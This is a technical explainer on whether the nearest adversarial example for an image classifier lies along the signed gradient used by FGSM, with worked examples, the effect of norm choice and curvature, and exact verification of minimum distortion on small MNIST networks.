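# Whether the nearest adversarial example lies in the direction of the signed gradient

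## The nearest adversarial example and the signed gradient

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier that had labeled it correctly now gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described such examples for image-recognition networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and found them with a slow numerical search. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a one-step method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM computes how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the error. The signed gradient is this pattern of ups and downs.

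The nearest adversarial example lies in the direction of the signed gradient for some classifiers but not for others. This depends on the shape of the classifier around the input and, less obviously, on how one measures distance. FGSM, which searches only along the signed gradient, takes little compute and often works. But when the nearest adversarial example lies in another direction, relying on FGSM alone overstates the classifier's robustness.

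### Scores, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes a score for each class. For an image, the numbers are the pixel intensities, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1 and can be read as probabilities.

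The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the correct class is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient g = ∇ₓL(x, y), which lists the slope of the loss along each of the d coordinates of x. The signed gradient keeps only the sign of each slope, so its entries are +1, −1 or 0.

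The classifier's answer, though, depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. The answer changes when a margin reaches zero. The inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score form the decision boundary. With two classes, the loss depends only on the single margin and rises as the margin falls, so the gradients of the loss and the margin point in exactly opposite directions. With more classes, the two gradients need not be opposite. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives a formula in which the cross-entropy gradient combines the score gradients of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. An input, however, crosses the boundary with one particular rival.

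### Smallest distance and highest loss

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as a minimisation. Given an image and a target class, find the shortest change that makes the classifier answer with that class while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein drop the target and accept any rival class j:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x + δ) for some j ≠ y, and x + δ is a valid input.

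Here f_j is the score of class j and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under a stated norm. A solution x + δ is a nearest adversarial example, and its distance ‖δ‖ is the minimum distortion of x. There may be several solutions. The problem is non-convex and, for any interesting classifier, NP-hard, so in practice nobody solves it exactly for a large network.

FGSM is a solution to a different problem. The attacker fixes a perturbation budget ε in advance, the largest change allowed to any pixel, and asks for the highest loss within it. FGSM takes one step of that size:

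x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Π moves any coordinate outside the budget back within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be, and PGD became the standard test.

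With two classes, finding the nearest adversarial example and maximizing the loss within a distortion budget have the same answer when the budget equals the minimum distortion. No input within that budget has a negative margin, and at least one has a margin of zero. Since the loss rises as the margin falls, the inputs with the highest loss are the nearest adversarial examples, however curved the boundary is. With a larger budget, the highest loss lies past the boundary, but not necessarily in the direction of the boundary's nearest point.

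With three or more classes, maximising the loss can also miss the nearest adversarial example, even at the right budget. Suppose one input within the budget gives the correct class and a rival a probability of 0.5 each, so that they tie and the cross-entropy loss is 0.69. Another input gives the correct class 0.4 and two rivals 0.3 each. Its loss is higher, at 0.92, but the classifier still labels it correctly. An attack that maximises the best rival's score minus the correct class's score avoids this problem.

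*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives a practical reason to use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful change. Estimates of the minimum distortion for every test input give the robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) at any distortion budget, whereas a run of PGD gives it at only one.

A fixed-budget attack can also search for the nearest adversarial example if it is run at a series of budgets and the smallest that succeeds is kept. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this when comparing 102 attack implementations. It scored each by how close its distances came to the shortest found by any of the attacks, with 100 for a perfect match. On five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best attack on the largest-pixel-change measure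 was a refined version of PGD, which scored 97.6. The worst FGSM implementation scored 62.9, so a single step can do poorly even when the budget is chosen for each image. But an implementation of *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which is designed to find small changes, scored only 46.8, which suggests that the quality of the search matters more than whether the attack starts from a fixed budget.

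Most published comparisons between the signed gradient and the adversarial direction use a PGD perturbation as a stand-in for the nearest adversarial example. But PGD searches for high loss and stops at whichever local maximum it reaches. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many random points around the same image and found many separate maxima, with similar losses and at angles of close to 90 degrees to each other. These cannot all lie near the signed gradient, because of ten changes at right angles to one another, at least one must have a cosine of 0.32 or less with any given direction. Some of the perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. This is good evidence that the loss is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, but much weaker evidence about where the nearest adversarial example lies.

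Attacks designed to find small changes also only approximate the nearest adversarial example, and Croce and Hein report that existing ones sometimes drastically overestimate the minimum distortion. A complete verifier can avoid this error because, given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example within a given distortion or proves that none exists. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification to construct adversarial examples and prove that their distortion was minimal.

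### The norm changes the answer

Research on adversarial examples usually measures the size of a change by its L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, or its L2 norm, which is its Euclidean length. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, appears below mostly as a by-product.

Suppose the classifier is linear, with two classes. Let m be the margin at x, and let g now stand for the direction in which the margin falls fastest, with entries equal to the rates of fall. Up to a positive factor this is the loss gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the nearest adversarial change in closed form:

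under L-infinity, δ = (m / ‖g‖₁) · sign(g)

under L2, δ = (m / ‖g‖₂²) · g

Under L-infinity every coordinate has its own allowance, and using one up takes nothing from the others. The best plan is to spend all of them in full, even where the slope is tiny. Under L2 the coordinates draw on a common allowance, so it pays to spend in proportion to the slope. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived both from one formula. For a budget σ in the Lp norm, the worst change to a linear loss has entries

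σ · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, so the magnitudes drop out and only the signs remain. At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the result is the gradient, rescaled. As p approaches 1, the whole change concentrates on the steepest coordinate. The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures the change. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient.

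The nearest adversarial example is defined only relative to a norm. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-dimensional gradient with entries 0.5 and 0.1, which makes an angle of 33.7 degrees with its own sign. If we add a margin of 0.3, the nearest adversarial example under L-infinity is 0.5 away, with both coordinates moved by 0.5. Under L2, the coordinates move by 0.58 and 0.12, for a distance of 0.59. The L-infinity solution has a Euclidean length of 0.71, about 20 per cent longer than the L2 solution, while the L2 solution is farther away under L-infinity because it moves one coordinate by more than 0.5.

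Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Their classifier had an error rate of 1.6 per cent when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and a signed-gradient step of 0.25 per pixel raised it to 99 per cent. With more than two classes, the signed gradient may not point towards the nearest adversarial example even if the classifier is linear, because the closest boundary is with the class that has the smallest ratio of margin to dual norm, while the cross-entropy gradient also depends on all the other classes.

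For curved classifiers, everything above holds only to first order. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that a signed-gradient step reaches the highest loss within an L-infinity budget ε up to an error of order ε², and that a step along the gradient does the same under L2. This result does not determine the direction of the true maximum, because very different changes to the input can reach nearly the same loss. How useful the guarantee is at a given ε depends on local linearity, meaning how nearly constant the gradient stays within the budget. Under gradient masking, the guarantee is of little use because the gradient at the input is a poor guide for attacks even though adversarial examples are close by.

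Measuring perturbations in the wrong norm can also make FGSM look worse than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations were on average five times as long as their own on a small network for MNIST handwritten digits, and about 25 times as long on GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier. But they measured Euclidean length, which is the wrong measure for an L-infinity attack. They also gave FGSM a single budget for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images. These two choices must account for some of the gap. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) adds that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce minimal changes.

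### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. For a gradient and its own sign there is a simple formula. Multiplying each entry by its sign and adding up gives the L1 norm, and a vector of d entries of ±1 has length √d, so

cos(g, sign g) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂).

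The cosine between the gradient g and its sign vector lies between 1/√d and 1, where d counts only the nonzero entries of g. This follows from the inequalities between the L1 and L2 norms in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020). The value depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the coordinates. If the entries behave like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the cosine is close to √(2/π), or 0.80. If one of 100 entries is 10 and the other 99 are 0.1, the L1 norm is 19.9, the L2 norm is 10.05, and the cosine is 0.20.

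In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) used the square of this quantity to measure density and found dense gradients throughout the training of a CIFAR-10 network. Those gradients were with respect to the network's weights, so the density of gradients with respect to pixels has to be measured separately.

If the boundary is linear, the distance to it along the signed gradient is 1/cos times the shortest Euclidean distance, which is 1.25 times in the Gaussian case and five times in the lopsided one. A cosine of 0.80 between the signed gradient and the nearest L2 adversarial change may therefore not indicate curvature, so the fair comparison for an L2 result is with the gradient itself.

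Under L-infinity, both changes often have every entry at +ε or −ε. If a share p of the d signs match, the matching coordinates add pd·ε² to the inner product and the others subtract (1 − p)d·ε². Both vectors have length ε√d, so the cosine is 2p − 1. The changes are perpendicular when half the signs match, and the cosine reaches 0.8 only when 90 per cent do. Even a small cosine can be unlikely to arise by chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so with coin-flip signs the cosine would typically stray from zero by about 0.018, and 55 per cent agreement, a cosine of 0.10, would be very unlikely. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, which makes the real spread wider. When some entries lie strictly between −ε and +ε, the formula 2p − 1 fails and one has to compute the cosine in full.

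Sign agreement also counts every coordinate equally, even though some coordinates affect the classifier more than others. In the earlier example, the gradient has one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 0.1. Suppose a change of ±ε in each coordinate has the right sign on the large entry and on 49 of the small ones. Exactly half the signs match, so the change is perpendicular to the signed gradient, but its first-order effect is still 9.9ε out of a possible 19.9ε.

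### Valid pixel values

A valid attack cannot make a black pixel darker, so it leaves the pixel unchanged where the signed gradient points that way. This happens often on MNIST, where most of each image is plain background. If the pixel limits block 40 per cent of the coordinates completely and leave the rest free, the cosine between the signed gradient and its valid version is √0.6, or about 0.77, even with no curvature. Anyone who compares directions without accounting for these limits will wrongly attribute their effect to the classifier.

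The limits can also move the nearest adversarial example further away. In the two-dimensional case above, if the first coordinate can change by at most 0.4 and the second by at most 1.0, clipping the original step of 0.5 leaves changes of 0.4 and 0.5. These lower the margin by 0.25, which is 0.05 too little to reach the boundary. To reach it, the second coordinate has to move by 1.0 instead of 0.5, which doubles the minimum distortion. Croce and Hein's attack takes the limits into account. DeepFool finds the nearest point on the linearised boundary and then clips it, whereas their attack solves for the nearest valid point directly, in roughly the time it takes to sort the coordinates.

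## Two small classifiers worked by hand

### Where one signed step is exact

A linear classifier with two classes has the margin w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, coordinate i can take at most ε|wᵢ| off a positive margin, and all the coordinates together can take off ε‖w‖₁. The margin therefore first reaches zero at

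ε = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

This is the distance in the closed form given earlier for L-infinity, and the change that covers it is −ε · sign(w).

FGSM makes the same change. In logistic regression the loss at margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is −w / (1 + eᵐ). The gradient grows longer as the margin falls, so the loss is not linear, but the gradient's signs are the same at every input. FGSM moves every coordinate to its limit in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the highest loss within the budget as long as each partial derivative keeps its sign there, even if the derivatives vary in size.

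The allowed changes form a box, and a linear function on a box has a maximum at a corner. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) therefore describes FGSM as a linear programme whose objective coefficients are the entries of the gradient at the original image. PGD solves a new programme at each step. For a two-class linear model, all these programmes have the same solution, so PGD ends at FGSM's corner. When Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, most pixel changes also ended at full size, but this does not show which corner PGD had reached.

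Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM with a step of 0.25 raised a linear classifier's error on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, about 97 per cent of the digits were correctly labelled before the attack and had their nearest adversarial example within that step. Because FGSM is exact on a linear classifier, no attack of that size could have worked on the 1 per cent still classified correctly. On a curved classifier, an FGSM error rate can show that adversarial examples exist within the step, but not that they are absent where FGSM fails.

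Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the damage to the number of coordinates. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If all the weights had the same size |w|, a signed step of ε per pixel would reduce the margin by 784ε|w|. Changing each pixel by ε with a random sign, which has the same L-infinity size, would typically move the margin by only 28ε|w|, up or down.

### A linear classifier with three classes

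A third class is enough to break the agreement, even if every score is still linear. Take a classifier with two inputs, and write u = (u₁, u₂) for the change from the original input, (0, 0). Its scores for classes A, B and C are

f_A = 2

f_B = 1 + u₁

f_C = −2u₁ + 2u₂

and A is correct. At the original input the scores are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy gradient adds up the rivals' weights in proportion to their probabilities:

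0.245 · (1, 0) + 0.090 · (−2, 2) = (0.065, 0.180)

Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves along (+, +). After a step of size r, B's score is 1 + r. C's score is still 0 because its two terms cancel. The answer changes at r = 1, when B ties with A.

The boundary with C is closer than the boundary with B. The margin over B is 1 − u₁, and its weights have an L1 norm of 1, which puts the boundary at a distance of 1. The margin over C is 2 + 2u₁ − 2u₂. This margin is twice as large at the starting point, but its weights have an L1 norm of 4, so the boundary is only 0.5 away. The nearest adversarial example is (−0.5, 0.5), in the direction (−, +). The signed gradient is at right angles to that direction, and a step along it has to be twice as long to reach a boundary.

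B is the most likely rival, but C has the smaller ratio of margin to dual norm, the quantity that DeepFool and Croce and Hein's attack compare at every step. The cross-entropy gradient weights the rivals by their probabilities instead, and these depend on the scale of the scores. Halving all three scores leaves every decision and boundary unchanged, but B is then only 1.65 times as likely as C, down from 2.72. Before this weighting, C's effect on the first coordinate is twice as strong as B's and opposite in sign, so C now outweighs B and the signed gradient becomes (−, +). This is the direction of the nearest adversarial example, which is the same as before the scores were halved. Croce and Hein prove that rescaling the scores does not affect their attack.

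Taking more steps does not fix the error. With a budget of 0.6, PGD starts along (+, +), which makes B even more likely, and ends at (0.6, 0.6), where A leads by 0.4. At (−0.6, 0.6), C leads by 0.4. Replacing cross-entropy with the best rival's score minus the correct class's score does not help either. That loss is highest at (−0.6, 0.6), but B is the best rival at the start, so the attack increases u₁ and never reaches that corner.

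A separate run against each rival does work. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, prove that this always finds an optimal attack on a linear classifier. They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input, and gave ordinary PGD two random starts on each. Where an adversarial example existed, one run per rival always found one, while ordinary PGD did so 96.16 per cent of the time. The rate for ordinary PGD fell to 92.39 per cent when only one of the two rivals was within reach, as in the example above with a budget of 0.6.

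The gain was smaller on trained networks. With the same number of gradient evaluations, attacking each rival in turn lowered the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 44.51 to 44.05 per cent. On an MNIST network, ordinary PGD was slightly more effective, leaving robust accuracy at 88.21 per cent, compared with 88.43 per cent when each rival was attacked in turn. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to the MNIST network being far from linear around its inputs, which made random starts matter more than the choice of loss.

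*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a classifier is confident of its answer, the cross-entropy gradient for a chosen target class is approximately the difference between the score gradients of the current class and the target. This helps to explain why naming the rival works, because that difference is the gradient of the one margin the attack has to bring to zero, and it leaves out the other rivals.

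The choice of rival seems to matter more when there are a thousand of them. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) attacked classifiers for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On a standard network, an attack that lowered only the correct class's probability succeeded on 85.0 per cent of images. Success rose to 98.7 per cent when the attack used the margin over the best rival, and to 98.0 per cent when it chose the leading rival early and kept it. With a similar budget of attempts, choosing the rival at random instead of not choosing one reduced success from 81 to 53 per cent.

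These attacks try random changes instead of following a gradient, so the results are not direct evidence about FGSM. Targeting the class that ranked second on the original image worked almost as well as waiting to see which class the attack moved toward, which suggests that the second-ranked class is usually a workable target. The experiment could not show whether that class was also the closest.

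### A classifier with a kink

With two classes there is no rival to get wrong, but the signed gradient can still mislead. Most neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. It is flat on one side of zero and has a slope of 1 on the other. Consider a two-class classifier with one such unit, whose margin near the original input is

g(u) = 1 − 0.5u₁ − 0.1u₂ − 3 · max(0, −u₂ − 0.1)

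At u = (0, 0) the ReLU is off. The margin falls by 0.5 per unit increase in u₁ and by 0.1 per unit increase in u₂, so the signed loss gradient is (+, +). Along that diagonal the margin is 1 − 0.6r, which reaches zero at r = 1.67.

If u₂ falls instead, the margin at first rises slightly. The ReLU switches on below u₂ = −0.1, and the margin then drops at a rate of 2.9 as u₂ falls. Along (+, −), the margin is 1.3 − 3.4r once r is above 0.1, and it reaches zero at r = 0.38. FGSM overestimates the minimum distortion more than fourfold, and its direction is again perpendicular to the direction of the nearest adversarial example.

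This classifier is linear on each side of the kink, so we can solve the problem on each side with the L1 formula and keep the smaller answer. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) points out that the same procedure would be exact for any ReLU network, but that large networks have far too many linear regions to check them all. A network with t ReLUs can have up to 2ᵗ combinations of active and inactive units.

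Suppose PGD has a budget of 0.4, slightly more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Starting from the original input, the signed gradient is (+, +) at every step, so PGD stops at (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is still 0.76. The adversarial corner is (0.4, −0.4), with a margin of −0.06. Changing the number of steps or the step size won't get PGD there from that start, because the gradient on the near side of the kink doesn't depend on what lies beyond it.

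A random start can help. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from the box, u₂ lies below −0.1 with probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent. The gradient there has signs (+, −), so PGD reaches the corner. With five independent starts, PGD finds the corner about 90 per cent of the time, and with ten, 99 per cent. These odds assume only one kink to cross. If ten coordinates each had to start beyond such a kink, a random start would succeed about once in 18,000 tries.

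*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example of the same failure, with a different cause. Lowering the correct class's score and raising the rival's require moves in opposite directions. The correct class's score changes faster at the input, so it determines the sign of the gradient. The attack moves to +2, the end of its budget, where the classifier is still right, although there is an adversarial example at −2. An attack that used only the rival's score would have moved in the right direction.

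### The rule at the nearest adversarial example

A general rule about the gradient at a nearest adversarial example holds for both classifiers. Suppose that x + δ is a nearest adversarial example under L-infinity, at distance r, that the margin over the rival class is smooth there, and that no pixel is at the limit of its valid range. Then every coordinate along which the margin has a nonzero slope at x + δ has moved by the full r, in the direction that lowers the margin at that point.

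If a coordinate with a non-zero slope had moved by less than r, we could move it slightly further in the direction that lowers the margin, taking the margin below zero. We could then pull all the coordinates that had moved by the full r back slightly without raising the margin above zero. This would give an adversarial example closer than the nearest one, which is impossible. A coordinate that had moved by r in the wrong direction leads to the same contradiction, because moving it back towards its original value would both reduce its change and lower the margin. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a proof along these lines.

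When no slope is zero, the rule becomes a formula. With m_j for the margin over the nearest rival j,

δ = −r · sign(∇m_j(x + δ))

The nearest adversarial example therefore always lies in the direction of the signed gradient of the right margin, taken at the adversarial example itself. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss at the input instead. Its direction can be wrong because the loss gives weight to the wrong rival classes, as in the three-class example, or because some slopes change sign between the input and the boundary, as in the example with the kink.

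The rule alone cannot identify the nearest adversarial example, because it holds at any boundary point with no closer boundary point nearby. In the example with the kink, FGSM's point at a distance of 1.67 also satisfies it. The fixed-budget problem has a similar condition. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) shows that at the point where a gradient attack converges, the signs of the change match those of the gradient. PGD's failed endpoint, (0.4, 0.4), also meets this condition.

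Under L2, the shortest change meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient at the nearest adversarial example. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses this property to check the quality of an attack. In the example with the kink, the nearest L2 change is (0.08, −0.44), which has length 0.44. Its cosine with the gradient at the original input is −0.03. The unsigned gradient is therefore just as misleading as the signed one, so taking signs does not cause the mismatch.

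*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics* applied both rules to boundary points found by Croce and Hein's attack. Under L2, more than 90 per cent of the correctly classified inputs had a boundary point whose cosine with the ideal direction was above 0.8. Under L-infinity, about 85 per cent passed a comparable test after 100 iterations. After 20 iterations, the full-size coordinates had the right signs, but many of the others still had slopes far from zero and should have moved further. A comparison of directions based on points from a short run will therefore include coordinates that have not settled.

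If the rule would push a pixel past its allowed range, that pixel stops at the limit and the rule still holds for the others. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) shows that, for a linear approximation of the classifier, finding the nearest adversarial example within the pixel limits is a convex problem that can be solved by searching over one number.

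A kink exactly at the nearest adversarial example is more troublesome. Take the margin

g(u) = 0.8 − u₁ + |u₂ − 0.2|

which a network can build from two ReLUs. At the original input both slopes favour an increase, so the signed gradient is (+, +). But the second coordinate should stop at 0.2, because beyond that point it raises the margin again. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this a reflection: as soon as an attack crosses the kink, the new slopes send it back. The nearest adversarial example is (0.8, 0.2), at a distance of 0.8. Along the signed gradient the margin falls to 0.6 and stays there forever, so FGSM fails at every budget. Yet the cosine between the two directions is 0.86, which most people would call good agreement. PGD with small steps succeeds here once the budget is slightly above 0.8, since it can move the second coordinate back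 and forth around 0.2 while the first keeps going.

### How curvature changes the signs

Slopes can also change sign gradually. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, model the loss around an input by adding the second-order Taylor term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the loss gradient at x and H is the Hessian, the d by d matrix whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which slope i changes as coordinate j moves. The gradient at the new point is g + Hδ. Slope i changes sign when the i-th entry of Hδ has the opposite sign to gᵢ and a larger magnitude. Within a budget r, the magnitude of that entry is at most r times the sum of |Hᵢⱼ| over all j. If every |gᵢ| is larger than this bound, no slope changes sign within the budget, and FGSM is exact for the quadratic model. The coordinates with the smallest slopes are the first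 to violate this condition.

Consider the margin

g(u) = 1 − 0.5u₁ − 0.1u₂ + u₁u₂

The smooth classifier has the same slopes at the original input as the one with the kink. Because of its product term, the best direction for u₂ depends on the value of u₁. Once u₁ is above 0.1, u₂ has to fall to lower the margin. FGSM moves both coordinates up, and along that diagonal the margin never drops below 0.91. The nearest adversarial example lies along (+, −) at r = 0.82.

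This time PGD finds the adversarial example when started from the original input. After a few steps u₁ passes 0.1, the second sign flips, and the attack turns towards the right corner. In the example with the kink, no sign flipped along PGD's path, because the slope changed in a direction that the attack never took. A large gap between FGSM and PGD is therefore a sign of curvature, but a small gap may only mean that both have missed the same adversarial example.

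In the quadratic model, only the cross terms can make a corner of the box other than the signed gradient's the best one. At every corner, each uᵢ² equals r², so a coordinate's own curvature adds the same amount to the loss whether the coordinate moves up or down.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues bound the minimum L2 distortion using the gradient, the largest curvature ν and the amount c by which the loss has to rise. Suppose the gradient has length 1, c is 1, and the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction is 0.5. Without curvature, the boundary is at distance 1. At ν = 4, the bounds place it between 0.50 and 0.59. If the loss curves in no other direction, a step along the gradient has to be 0.73 long to reach the boundary, so the shortest change must lean towards the curved direction. In a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the average cosine between the gradient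 and the most curved direction was 0.43, close to the 0.5 assumed here.

The Hessian of a ReLU network is exactly zero at a typical input, as it is in the example with the kink. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compare the gradients at two points a finite distance apart. Between u₂ = 0 and u₂ = −0.4, the kink changes the second slope by 3, an average curvature of 7.5. Between u₂ = 0 and u₂ = +0.4, the average curvature is zero, so this comparison can miss a kink if the second point lies in the wrong direction.

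Shrinking the gradient does not protect a classifier, and it can make the signs less reliable. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) observes that training methods that shrink the gradient's L1 norm at the training inputs produce sharp curvature near those inputs. These methods reduce |gᵢ| and increase |Hᵢⱼ| in the sign condition, so FGSM's signs stay correct only over a much smaller budget.

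The opposite case is a network whose gradient barely changes nearby. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that this is typical of convolutional networks with random weights. With high probability, the output's absolute value is at most a constant a, the gradient's length is at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

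By these bounds, the nearest adversarial example must lie within 2a/C of the input, and the gradient there is at most 19.5 degrees from the gradient at the input. By the L2 rule, the L2 change is parallel to the gradient at its endpoint, so its cosine with the gradient at the input is at least 0.94.

The same bounds guarantee much less for L-infinity. If the gradient's entries look like Gaussian draws, changing the gradient by a third of its length can, in the worst case, reverse the signs of the 57 per cent of entries that are smallest in magnitude. The nearest L-infinity change could then disagree with the signed gradient on more than half its coordinates, even though the gradient has hardly turned.

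## Small digit classifiers whose nearest adversarial examples were computed exactly

Solving each linear piece separately, as in the example with the kink, would take far too long even for a small trained network, but a complete verifier can rule out large groups of pieces at once. On small MNIST classifiers, this method is fast enough to find the true minimum distortion, so researchers can measure how much larger the distortions found by gradient attacks are.

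### How a verifier finds the minimum distortion

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the search as an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are linear already, so only the ReLUs need work. For a ReLU with input z and output h, the verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z over all the changes the budget allows. If l is negative and u is positive, it adds a switch a and the constraints

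h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

When a = 0 the output must be 0, and when a = 1 it must equal z, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. If the bounds show that z cannot change sign within the budget, the ReLU is stable and needs no switch. When all the ReLUs are stable, every score is linear within the budget, so the signed gradient of the appropriate margin points to the nearest adversarial example if pixel limits are ignored.

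The solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme. This relaxed problem includes every possible output of the network along with some impossible ones, so if it contains no adversarial example, none exists. Otherwise the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, solves both versions, and keeps splitting until it has found a genuine adversarial example or ruled out every branch.

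In the example with the kink, PGD missed an adversarial example within a budget of 0.4. A verifier bounds the margin over the whole box. The ReLU's input, −u₂ − 0.1, ranges from −0.5 to 0.3, and the relaxation allows outputs up to the straight line joining the ReLU's values at those endpoints. The lowest margin in the relaxed problem is the minimum of 0.55 − 0.5u₁ + 1.025u₂, which is −0.06 at (0.4, −0.4). The line meets the ReLU at that point, so the adversarial example is real. With a budget of 0.3, the same calculation gives a lowest margin of 0.28, which proves that there is no adversarial example within that budget.

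The minimum distortion must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.4, and a binary search narrows the range by repeatedly testing its midpoint. Carlini and colleagues did this with Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method for linear programmes to ReLUs. They started with a range from zero to the distance an ordinary attack had reached, and stopped when its ends were less than 0.001 apart. This takes about six queries from a starting distance of 0.042. Tjeng and colleagues can also avoid the binary search by making the radius a variable and having the solver minimise it.

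Either way, the verifier determines the distance much more precisely than the direction. Suppose it returns an adversarial example at 0.038 when the true minimum is 0.037, the margin is linear nearby, and its slopes are roughly Gaussian. The extra 0.001 is enough to reverse the sign of the change at the 13 per cent of pixels with slopes closest to zero. The cosine between the returned change and the ideal one could then be as low as 0.74.

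### Ten images and nine targets each

Carlini and colleagues trained a fully connected MNIST network with 24 units in each hidden layer, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97 per cent. They tried to get the network to classify each of ten test images as each of the nine wrong digits, in 90 searches. Each search started from the result of the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that minimises the distance from the original image plus a penalty for not reaching the target class. They repeated the 90 searches on a copy of the network adversarially trained with PGD.

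On the ordinary network, 38 of the 90 L-infinity searches finished before the time limit. For these, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On the adversarially trained network, 81 searches finished, and the attack averaged 0.211 against a true minimum of 0.193. The average improvement over the attack was 11.6 per cent on both networks. Searches under L1 were harder, because Reluplex needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to compute the distance. Only six L1 searches finished on the ordinary network, compared with 64 on the adversarially trained one, where the attack's distances were within about 6 per cent of the minimum.

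The 38 finished searches are not a fair sample, because the verifier mostly finished where an adversarial example was close. The attack's average distance on the ordinary network was 0.063 over all 90 searches, which means it averaged about 0.078 on the 52 that ran out of time. The attack may have done better or worse on those 52 than on the 38.

Some of the attack's errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30 or 40 per cent closer than the one the attack had found. When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for others too. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the verifier found adversarial examples between 21 and 47 per cent closer than the attack's, depending on the target.

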